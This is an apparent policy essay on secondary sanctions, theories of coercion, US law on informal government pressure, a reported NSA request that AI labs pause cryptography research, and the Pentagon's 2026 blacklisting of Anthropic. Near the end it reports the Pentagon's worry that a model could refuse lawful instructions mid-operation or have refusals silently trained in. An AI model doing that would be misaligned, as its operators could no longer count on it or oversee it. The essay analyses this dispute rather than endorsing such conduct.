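The most direct evidence on banks comes from *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026), which tracked correspondent relationships between 2021 and 2025. Among sanctioned banks that reported at least one correspondent, the share with a dollar correspondent fell from 87 percent before sanctions to 28 percent afterward, and the share with a euro correspondent fell from 85 to 22 percent. Banks that kept some access to dollars typically needed about a third more steps to reach banks in their main trading partners.

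American banks closed these accounts to obey a primary sanction, and many European banks had similar laws to obey, since the European Union and Britain often sanctioned the same banks. But sanctioned banks also lost correspondents in Asia and some correspondents that dealt in yuan. China had imposed no such ban, so fear of American penalties is a more likely explanation there.

Matvos and Neiman also looked at unsanctioned banks in Russia, Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Myanmar, the four countries where sanctions spread fastest. These banks also lost Western connections and turned to the yuan, although they could have picked up the business that sanctioned banks lost. In 2021 the dollar or the euro offered the shortest payment route from Belarusian banks to more than 80 percent of foreign financial institutions. By 2025 the figure was below half, and the yuan offered the shortest route to about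 20 percent. Outside the four countries, the yuan's share rose by only about one percentage point.

An earlier round of sanctions, in 2014, allows a cleaner test because it left most Russian companies free to borrow. The United States and the European Union restricted lending to a small group of large Russian firms but set no rule about currency. Even so, the dollar's share of cross-border bank lending to Russia fell from 65 to 25 percent by 2021, while the euro's rose from 20 to 45 percent. Garofalo, Rosso and Vicquéry (2025), in *Sanctions and Currencies in Global Credit*, used confidential data on every bank in Britain to find out why. Banks with parents in sanctioning countries cut their lending to Russia by about half relative to other banks. But both groups moved out of dollars, and the growth in euro debt came entirely from Russian firms not under sanctions.

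The same borrower paid about 0.55 percentage points more for a dollar loan than for a comparable euro loan. Lenders evidently wanted compensation for the risk that an American bank would refuse to pass on a repayment. The threat of secondary sanctions weakened itself by pushing lending into other currencies, which reduced the share of lending that the United States and its allies could control, through either their banks or the dollar, from nearly 100 to about 74 percent.

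The December 2023 order's effect on trade is harder to establish. Astrov and colleagues report that Russia's goods imports fell to $67 billion in the first quarter of 2024, down 10.6 percent from a year earlier, despite strong domestic demand. Imports from Turkey dropped by around a third in January and February. Imports from China were 14.2 percent lower in March than a year earlier, but slightly higher than in February. The evidence that payment problems caused these declines is anecdotal. Larger Chinese banks stopped accepting yuan payments from Russian companies in April, and Russian companies began making arrangements with smaller banks in May. Trade between the two countries then started to recover, according to GIS Reports' *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership*.

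Oil tankers offer a useful comparison. Washington, Brussels and London have each listed ships that carry Russian oil, but only an American listing poses a serious threat to anyone who deals with the ship. Brooks and Harris (2025), in *An update on the efficacy of sanctions against Russia*, compared February to July 2025 with the same months of 2021. Ships on the American list carried about 80 percent less, a much sharper fall than for ships on European lists alone, while unlisted ships carried roughly 80 percent more. They caution that this is only a correlation. Just eight ships in their sample were on the American list alone, and the ships were not chosen at random. KSE Institute (2026) also found that American listings led ships to use more concealment, so some of the missing oil may have travelled undetected.

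A later Brookings analysis, *The fading efficacy of US shadow fleet sanctions*, followed the ships on the American sanctions list until August 2026. Their cargoes fell from an average of 35 million barrels a month in 2023 and 2024 to 7 million in 2025, then began to rise again, most clearly in July 2026. The United States had listed no new ships since January 2025 and had not punished companies for dealing with those already listed. Brookings concludes that fear of American sanctions was fading, which would mean a lower p and would bring the ships back. But war with Iran had also squeezed the world's oil supply, so a cargo of Russian crude was probably worth more, and the higher M would have had the same effect.

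### Whether the target changes course

A third party can give in completely even if the target does not. In December 2019 Congress threatened to sanction companies that laid pipe for Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. The main contractor, Allseas of Switzerland, left the project practically overnight, according to Hilgenstock. Russia still finished the pipeline, but after a long delay.

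*Hard Then, Harder Now* notes that scholars have long doubted that sanctions change policy. Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues, who compiled the best-known list of cases, counted about a third of them as at least partial successes. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes in an earlier edition of the list and accepted only five. He argued that 18 of the others had been settled by force. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a success and what other factors contributed to it, so neither figure can be used as the odds for a new case.

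Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that a target will resist if it expects many more conflicts with the same government, because giving in now weakens its position in the next one. A target that expects good relations afterwards has less to fear from conceding. Governments therefore tend to get more from their friends than from their enemies, though they threaten their enemies more often.

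Iran is probably the best evidence that secondary sanctions work. In 2015, five years after the banking law, it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief. The banks' withdrawal surely contributed, but Europe had also stopped buying Iranian oil and Iran had elected a president who wanted a deal. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and brought the sanctions back, although nobody had yet found Iran in breach. Since then, any target deciding whether to concede has had reason to ask how long its relief will last.

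Russia, by contrast, was still fighting in Ukraine almost two years after the 2023 order. It had found other buyers and sellers. Hilgenstock puts its oil exports at $189 billion in 2024, compared with $181 billion in 2021. Astrov and colleagues estimate that in 2023, before the order, Russia's imports of the goods most useful for making weapons were between 60 and 170 percent of their 2021 level. The low figure includes a discount for the poorer quality of Chinese components that replaced European ones, and the high figure does not.

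### European attempts to resist

The European Union regards secondary sanctions as illegal and has tried to protect its companies from them. Its 1996 blocking statute forbids these companies from complying with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It also makes foreign judgments based on those sanctions unenforceable in the Union and lets companies sue for damages. When the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, European companies pulled out of Iran anyway.

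The statute changed little. A company that obeys Washington now risks a European penalty, so it leaves Iran when p × G is greater than M plus the penalty it expects at home. If G is 10, M is 1 and p is 50 percent, the company expects to lose 5 by staying. It would stay only if it expected a European penalty above 4 for leaving, and companies evidently expected less than that.

In early 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, a payment channel that would let European and Iranian companies trade without sending money through banks that Washington could threaten. It completed one transaction, a sale of medical goods in 2020, and its owners dissolved it in 2023. A manufacturer that used INSTEX could avoid those banks but still risked losing its own American customers and bank accounts.

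The blocking statute was somewhat more effective in court. Telekom Deutschland, a German telephone company, had cancelled its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank on the American list. About half of its parent group's turnover came from the United States. In December 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may normally cancel a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that it did so to obey American sanctions, it must prove otherwise, and a court can annul the cancellation. The judges made an exception where annulment would cause the company disproportionate losses, taking into account whether it had asked the European Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions. The ruling gave a sanctions target a way to sue a third party that dropped it. But the exception is most useful to companies with a lot of American business,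 which are also the ones Washington can most easily pressure.

### How far this applies to a lab at home

Secondary coercion, the domestic counterpart of a secondary sanction, means pressing a target by threatening its suppliers, customers or investors. A company that uses a lab's model to write software and also sells to the government is in much the same position as a bank with one Iranian customer. The company can buy a similar model elsewhere, so M is small, and it might lose all its government work, so G is large. Even a slight chance of punishment could make it drop the lab. If the threat is vague, its lawyers may tell it to stop using the model even for work unrelated to the government.

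A cloud company has more reason to hold out. A large lab spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing, and the cloud company may also own part of the lab, so M is closer to 6 than to 1. The cloud company also knows that the government runs much of its own work on the big cloud companies' services, which would make punishing one of them awkward, as it is with a major Chinese bank.

The legal position at home is very different. Washington threatens a foreign bank because it cannot order that bank to drop a customer. An American supplier is already within its jurisdiction, so the government could simply forbid sales to a lab if a statute allowed it. Threatening the supplier is most useful to officials who lack the authority to give that order, or who expect to lose if someone challenges it. An American lab and its supplier can both bring a challenge, because both have constitutional rights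 against the government. Their employees and customers also vote. If a court blocks a penalty, the probability of that penalty falls close to zero, though the supplier may still worry about its next contract.

A lab would find secondary sanctions harder to escape than a country does. Russia could turn to Chinese banks and Indian refineries, which had little to fear from Washington or were too important to punish. An American lab would need a cloud company with tens of thousands of advanced chips to spare and no American business to lose. Even a foreign company would probably be running American-designed chips, and would need Washington's permission to buy more. The lab would also have less time, because many of its customers can cancel at short notice. If it won in court after a year, they might already have moved to a competitor.

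## Where buying and regulating end and coercion begins

A government can cost a lab a great deal of money without coercing it, for example by choosing a competitor's model or enforcing a law that applies to everyone. Coercion requires a threat, and philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about how to tell a threat from an offer.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Before that debate began, most writers equated coercion with force or threats of force, usually by the state. John Stuart Mill took a broader view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*. He thought public opinion could control people as effectively as law, and compared shutting someone out of earning a living to putting them in prison.

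In a 1969 article, Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers. As Kiener summarises the distinction in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they agree. "Worse off" needs a point of comparison, which Nozick called the baseline.

Nozick considered both what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen as baselines. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning for no reason says he will skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat the slave. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, so he called it a threat.

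Harry Frankfurt thought the normal course of events was a poor baseline for judging whether a proposal is a threat. In his example, given in the course handout *Coercion* (2026), a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed instead that there is no threat if the target would have been just as badly off without the proposer's involvement.

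Alan Wertheimer, who published a book on coercion in 1987, accepted that different disputes call for different baselines, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. He also set two conditions for coercion. The proposal must be wrongful, because it would leave the target worse off than it has a right to be, and the target must be entitled to give in. In Kiener's examples, a person may not kill someone to save a flower bed, but may damage a car to avoid losing an arm. A wrongful threat to cancel one small contract might therefore give a lab no excuse for dropping a limit that prevents serious harm, while a threat that would bankrupt the lab would give it a better excuse.

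Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, objected to defining coercion in terms of rights. People usually think coercion is wrong because it takes away freedom, and they want to know whether someone was coerced before deciding who was in the right. A definition that requires settling the rights first doesn't help them much. Under such a definition, a lab and a ministry could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether it was coercion if they disagreed about who had what rights.

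If coercion is defined without reference to rights, a police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot is coercing him, just as a robber coerces his victim. Many philosophers accept that result, but it makes every enforced law coercive, so the word no longer separates ordinary regulation from abuse. A definition based on rights is more useful for judging what officials do to a lab, provided that both sides say which right they disagree about.

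### From refusing to buy to cutting off a lab

Suppose a defence ministry wants a lab to lift a limit on military uses of its model, and the lab refuses. The ministry's mildest response is to decline to buy. Hardly anyone disputes the general principle that no seller is entitled to a customer's business, although an existing contractor may object if the ministry is punishing it for something it said.

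A ministry might offer to buy a lab's model only if the lab lifts a restriction on it. Buyers have a right to decide what they pay for, so this seems fair if the ministry wants a less restricted model for its own use. It seems less fair if the ministry demands that the lab lift the restriction for every customer. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2013, when it held that the government could not require groups receiving AIDS funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the programme it was funding.

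The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought an offer could coerce someone who had no acceptable way to refuse it. In his example, a millionaire offers to pay for a sick child's treatment if the child's mother, who is poor, has sex with him. On that view, the ministry could coerce a lab through the terms of an ordinary purchase if the lab would collapse without the contract. Under Nozick's moral baseline, those terms would not be coercive if the ministry never owed the lab a contract.

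If the ministry bars its contractors from using the model on its work, it affects companies that had no part in the dispute. The premise now is that a buyer's authority over its own work extends to the tools its contractors use. This is easy to defend when a tool is unsafe, since an air force can reject a cracked bolt no matter which subcontractor supplied it. The lab will reply that safety is a pretext if the ministry would accept the same model without the limit. But the ministry may regard the limit itself as the defect, because it fears the model will refuse an instruction in the middle of an operation.

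Finally, the ministry can bar its contractors from all dealings with the lab. A contractor that uses the lab's model to design tractors would have to stop, even if its only government work is repairing trucks. The ministry assumes that anyone who sells to it must let it choose their other business partners. Zimmerman, who opposed a baseline of rights, would also object here. He thought an offer coerces when the person making it also keeps the target from something better, as when an employer offers a poorly paid job and prevents the worker from finding another.

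Since August 2020, American law has generally barred federal agencies from contracting with a company that uses certain equipment from Huawei or ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, as an important part of any system, even one unrelated to government work. Defenders of such a rule can argue that a company's networks are connected, so a compromised router in one office endangers the rest. That is a reason to stop contractors using a product, but a much weaker reason to stop them investing in its maker or renting servers to it, because a cloud company can host a lab without putting the lab's model on government systems.

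The choice of baseline matters most in the middle cases. The table assumes that last year the lab sold its model to both the ministry and its contractors.

| What the ministry does | Is the lab worse off than last year? | Worse off than without the ministry? | Worse off than it has a right to be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to buy | Yes | No | No, unless the ministry is punishing protected speech |
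| Buys only on its terms | Yes, if the lab refuses | No | No, if the terms cover only the purchase |
| Bars the model from contractors' work for the ministry | Yes | No, if contractors can keep that work separate | Depends on whether the model endangers the work |
| Bars contractors from all dealings with the lab | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the dealings themselves create a danger |

Last year's revenue is too sensitive a baseline because it counts every lost sale as an injury. On Frankfurt's baseline, coercion begins in the last row. Without the ministry, there would be no ministry work for the model to do, but the tractor business would still exist.

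### What American law lets officials do

The First Amendment partly defines what a lab has a right to. In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people. The commission reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecutions, and it gave the lists to local police. An officer would then visit to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor sent the books back. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but in Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963) the Supreme Court held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship. Four publishers had brought the case, so the law protected them even though the distributor had given in.

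A federal appeals court applied the same principle to payments in Backpage v. Dart (2015). Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official stationery, demanding that they stop handling payments for Backpage, a classified advertising site with a large section of sex adverts. He mentioned the money-laundering laws. Both companies stopped handling the site's payments within days. Judge Richard Posner wrote that Dart was free to criticise the site but not to use the power of his office to threaten its payment companies, and ordered him to stop. Because the order bound only the sheriff, it could not make either company resume service.

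The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, sued Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, over this kind of informal pressure. Bantam Books was then the only Supreme Court precedent on such pressure, according to *Supreme Court Unanimously Rules in Favor of NRA in Free Speech Case* by the ACLU, which represented the NRA before the Court. After a school shooting in 2018, Vullo publicly urged banks and insurers to consider the reputational risks of dealing with gun groups. The NRA alleged that she also privately told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring such groups.

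In May 2024 all nine justices held that the NRA had plausibly alleged a First Amendment violation, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. Vullo could enforce insurance law, even against the NRA's own insurance programmes, and say what she liked about guns, but she could not use her power over insurers to punish the NRA's views. In 2025 the appeals court dismissed the suit anyway, finding that the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to make Vullo personally liable. Officials who do the same thing now will find that defence harder to use.

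According to the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Supreme Court Unanimously Sides with Judge McAvoy Reverses Second Circuit*, courts look mainly at the official's authority over the listener, the content and purpose of the message, and its effect. Some lower courts had turned such factors into a four-part test. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned against relying on it and preferred the single question of whether a reasonable listener could take the message, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that coercing an intermediary does not by itself violate the First Amendment. The targeted speaker must also show that the coercion censored its speech or punished it for speaking.

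In two 1996 cases, the Supreme Court held that a government generally may not drop a contractor for its speech or political loyalties, even if it could drop the same contractor for no reason. In one, Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and criticised its commissioners until they ended his contract. In the other, O'Hare Truck Service lost its place on an Illinois city's list of towing companies after its owner refused to give money to the mayor's campaign. In a case like Umbehr's, the contractor has to show that speech was a substantial reason for the decision. The government can still win by proving that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its needs as a buyer outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking.

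Justice Antonin Scalia dissented in both cases, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas. He pointed out that American politicians had always rewarded their supporters with contracts. The majority left open whether a bidder with no existing contract has the same protection, so a lab that has never sold to the government has a weaker claim than one that already has a contract.

These cases fit a lab imperfectly. Publicly criticising autonomous weapons is clearly speech, but refusing a contract term may only be bargaining, and the government can say it ended the contract over the term and not the criticism. Judges then have to work out the real reason from what officials said and did, as happened in Anthropic's 2026 lawsuits.

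### WikiLeaks, Operation Choke Point and the law firms

The law is less useful when nobody can prove why an intermediary acted. In late November 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing leaked American diplomatic cables. Staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, contacted Amazon, which was hosting the site, and Amazon removed it. The company denied that the inquiry was the reason and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. PayPal cut off donations and cited a letter in which the State Department had called the publication illegal, though the department had sent the letter to WikiLeaks, not PayPal. Visa and Mastercard also cut off donations within days.

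WikiLeaks found other hosts and stayed online, but said in 2011 that it had lost 95 percent of its revenue. The US Treasury had declined to put it on a sanctions list for lack of evidence, so the payment companies' cut-off had roughly the effect of a sanction without any official having to justify one. The clearest legal defeat for the cut-off came in Iceland, where the Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner in 2013 to resume processing donations. No American court decided whether Lieberman had gone too far, and coercion would have been harder to prove than in Vullo because, as a senator, he had no power to fine Amazon.

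The US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point in 2013 to stop fraudsters from taking money out of people's bank accounts. It sent more than fifty subpoenas to banks and the payment companies they served, and one bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored signs of fraud. But bank supervisors had also published a list of "high-risk" businesses that included payday lenders and sellers of guns and tobacco, many of them legal. Some payday lenders lost their bank accounts and blamed the government.

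It is hard to say how much of this was coercion. Banks had commercial reasons to avoid payday lenders, and an internal watchdog at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the supervisors, found that the agency had played little part in the Justice Department's operation. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the department ended the operation in 2017. Payday lenders sued the supervisors but failed to get an early injunction, and they settled with the FDIC in 2019. A supervisor's vague warning probably mattered more to a bank than a subpoena, because the supervisor would inspect the bank again the next year.

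President Trump was far more explicit with law firms in 2025. In orders against Perkins Coie and several others, he criticised their past clients, lawyers and causes. He directed officials to restrict the firms' access to government buildings and suspend their lawyers' security clearances. He also told agencies to make contractors disclose any business with the firms, even if it was unrelated to government work, and, where the law allowed, to end contracts for which a contractor had hired one of the firms.

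The disclosure rule put pressure on the firms through their clients. A company can hire another law firm more easily than it can replace the government as a customer, and Perkins Coie told the court that its fifteen largest clients all had or sought government work. Paul Weiss settled within a week of the order against it, which its chairman said could have destroyed the firm. Eight more firms made deals before any order named them, and together the nine promised about $940 million of free legal work for causes the president supported.

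Four firms sued, and all won in the trial courts between May and June 2025. The judges permanently blocked the orders, finding that they punished the firms for protected speech and advocacy. The government appealed. Perkins Coie had obtained a temporary block on the client rules six days after the order against it, which suggests that courts can act before most customers leave. The firms' case was helped by the president's written reasons, whereas WikiLeaks could point only to a senator's inquiry, which Amazon denied was why it acted.

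### A request to stop research

In late 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, reportedly persuaded AI labs to stop some of their work without any public order. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography. The NSA also wanted them to confine further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Reuters' sources said that Google had paused too, and that Anthropic had been holding off since October (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported the request, but could not tell whether every lab had complied.

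The labs described their conduct differently. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported these to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and started adding safeguards against new attacks. They mentioned neither a pause nor a request for one, but cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Three days later the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies* (2026).

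If the reports are right, the factors from the Vullo case support different conclusions. The NSA's formal authority over the labs is unclear. It was considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at significant findings, but Reuters could not establish whether these would be binding or who would enforce them. But VandeHei reported that the agency sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A lab that needs officials' goodwill to release its next model has a reason to agree to their requests even if nobody threatens it.

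Nobody has reported a threat, and the request was apparently meant to keep dangerous methods from foreign spies, not to punish a lab for its opinions. Cryptographic work can still be protected speech, since a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment covers encryption source code. But a lab would find it hard to present this request as an attack on its views.

If the labs did stop, the effect was large. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. But the size of the effect does not show why the labs agreed to stop. Most theorists, Kiener notes, hold that a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake and hands over money out of pity has not been coerced. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research, so his company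 may have paused because he agreed. Anthropic has given no such explanation.

Whether the request was coercive depends mostly on what would have happened to a lab that refused. If the NSA would have accepted the refusal, it was only making a request. If it would have asked Congress for a law, it was warning of ordinary regulation. But if officials would have held up the lab's next model for reasons unrelated to the model's safety, they were coercing the lab, even if they never stated the threat. The public evidence does not show which of these the labs expected, and it is too limited to call the request coercive. A published rule would be easier to judge, because a lab could ask which statute authorised it and challenge it in court.

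## The Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon openly threatened Anthropic, set a deadline, and carried out the threat when the company refused. Both sides then had to explain themselves in court, so much more is public about this dispute than about the NSA's request. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic that August. The two sides agreed on most of the facts she set out but disagreed about why officials acted as they did.

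### From a contract term to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By February 2026 Claude was the only AI model used on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*.

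Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for the public. The military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. A source told Axios that a later Pentagon offer would have required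 Anthropic to allow the analysis of data bought from brokers on Americans' locations, web browsing and finances. If buying such data is legal, a promise to obey the law would not prevent that analysis.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the Pentagon's request into policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. The order presumably left his negotiators less room to make an exception. Amodei made his case publicly in a long essay that month and in a New York Times interview on 12 February.

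Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

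Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour later. A source told Axios that as Hegseth posted, Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the negotiations, was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal.

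Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the company's latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer had told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### How far the orders reached

A supply chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. It lets agencies exclude the product from those systems and from contractors' work on them. Hegseth went much further in his post, writing that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately. The formal determination was based on two procurement statutes, section 3252 of title 10 and section 4713 of title 41 of the United States Code, and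 neither authorizes such a ban.

| Order | Who had to act | What they had to stop | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Every federal agency | Using Anthropic's technology | Judge Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's post | Any company doing business with the military | All commercial activity with Anthropic | Judge Lin set it aside |
| Section 3252 designation | The Pentagon and contractors on its national security systems | Getting Anthropic's products for those systems | Judge Lin set it aside |
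| Section 4713 designation | The Pentagon and its contractors | Building Claude into the Pentagon's information systems | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military. Hegseth's post would have barred them from renting machines to Anthropic, selling Claude to their customers or buying more Anthropic shares. If all three had obeyed, Anthropic would have lost its main cloud suppliers at once, along with some of its largest investors. The formal designation required none of this, and a cloud company could keep hosting Anthropic as long as it kept Claude out of its Pentagon work.

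The government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban on commercial activity. But Hegseth never withdrew it, and at a hearing in March the government's lawyer refused to agree to an order blocking it. Judge Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the ban quietly by declining to sign new contracts with companies that ignored it. So a contractor's lawyer could believe the ban was unlawful and still advise the contractor to obey it.

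### What contractors, clouds and rivals did

Lockheed Martin, which earns most of its revenue from the US government, said within days that it would follow the president's and the Pentagon's direction. It expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single AI supplier. After its lawyers studied the designation, Microsoft said it would keep offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon. Google and Amazon also kept Claude available for work unrelated to defence.

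These responses fit the inequality that explained when banks drop a sanctioned customer. Lockheed had nearly its whole business at stake and could easily replace Claude. The cloud companies had far more to lose than Lockheed by dropping Anthropic, and they had good reason to think that a ban without a statute behind it would fail.

Smaller companies had less information. Several law firms told clients that the orders might apply broadly and suggested that Pentagon contractors reconsider their ties with Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company to ask what the dispute meant for them, and investors raised similar concerns. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that members had terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude. Axios had reported that the Pentagon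 would make companies certify that they did not use Claude in their workflows, which a contractor could easily read as covering its own office work.

Whether this was overcompliance depends on which order it is measured against. The cloud companies did less than Hegseth's post demanded, but a defence contractor that dropped Claude from civilian work did more than the formal designation required. According to the court record, one partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has no part in defence procurement. But Trump had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, so the partner may only have anticipated a request from the FDA.

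Some overcompliance therefore seems likely, but its scale is unknown. The figure of one hundred companies counts worried enquiries, not cancellations, and the trade associations had an interest in stressing the damage. Judge Lin also blocked the posts 27 days after they appeared, when many customers were still deciding what to do.

Federal agencies moved faster. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared AI service the same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The State Department told staff in an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The Treasury announced the following Monday that it was also ending its use of Anthropic's products.

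Rival labs stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Elon Musk's xAI had recently agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. OpenAI had red lines similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios, along with technical safeguards to enforce them. But it accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused. In an internal message, Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater".

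Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a petition asking their companies to take Anthropic's position, but this did not prevent OpenAI from taking the Pentagon's business. The week after the petition, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that they did not get to weigh in on military operations such as the strike on Iran, according to a CNBC report quoted by Techdirt.

### Judge Lin's rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to review designations under section 4713, so Anthropic challenged that designation there and everything else before Judge Lin in California. It had to win both cases to clear itself completely.

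Congress passed what became section 3252 in 2010, when it feared that foreign suppliers could hide malicious code in military systems. The section applies where "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it. Before using the section to exclude a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures the Pentagon considered.

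On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped the government from acting on the posts or the section 3252 designation. The order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching to another supplier by ordinary means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

Her final judgment of 27 August went against the government on nearly every claim. She found that Anthropic did not meet the definition, because the section covers covert acts and the company had stated its terms openly. The record contained no discussion of milder measures. Pentagon rules also required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, did the assessment instead, and finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly announced the result.

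Judge Lin also found that officials had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and had punished it for speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael wrote in his four-page memo that Anthropic had become a greater risk partly because it was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". His description of the company as an unacceptable threat was hard to reconcile with his "very close" email two days later and with the government's interest in Mythos, a new Anthropic model. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and the NSA and NASA had reportedly begun using it.

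The judge rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The Pentagon's operational argument

The Pentagon argued that a military has to know that its tools will work when commanders need them. It is not always clear what terms like "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapon" cover, and officials told Axios that they could not settle each case with a private company. The military has its own lawyers and procedures for deciding how to use what it buys. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objected to a vendor of critical software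 keeping control over lawful military uses.

Michael gave two examples of how such control might work. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about using Claude in a sensitive operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

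The argument also depends on the Pentagon being unable to tell what a model will do by reading its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anthropic trains each new version, so it could build a refusal into the next one without telling anyone. The Pentagon could not have fully protected itself by ending its own contract with Anthropic, because contractors had built Claude into products they sold to it. The country was also at war, and officials said this left no time to examine each use.

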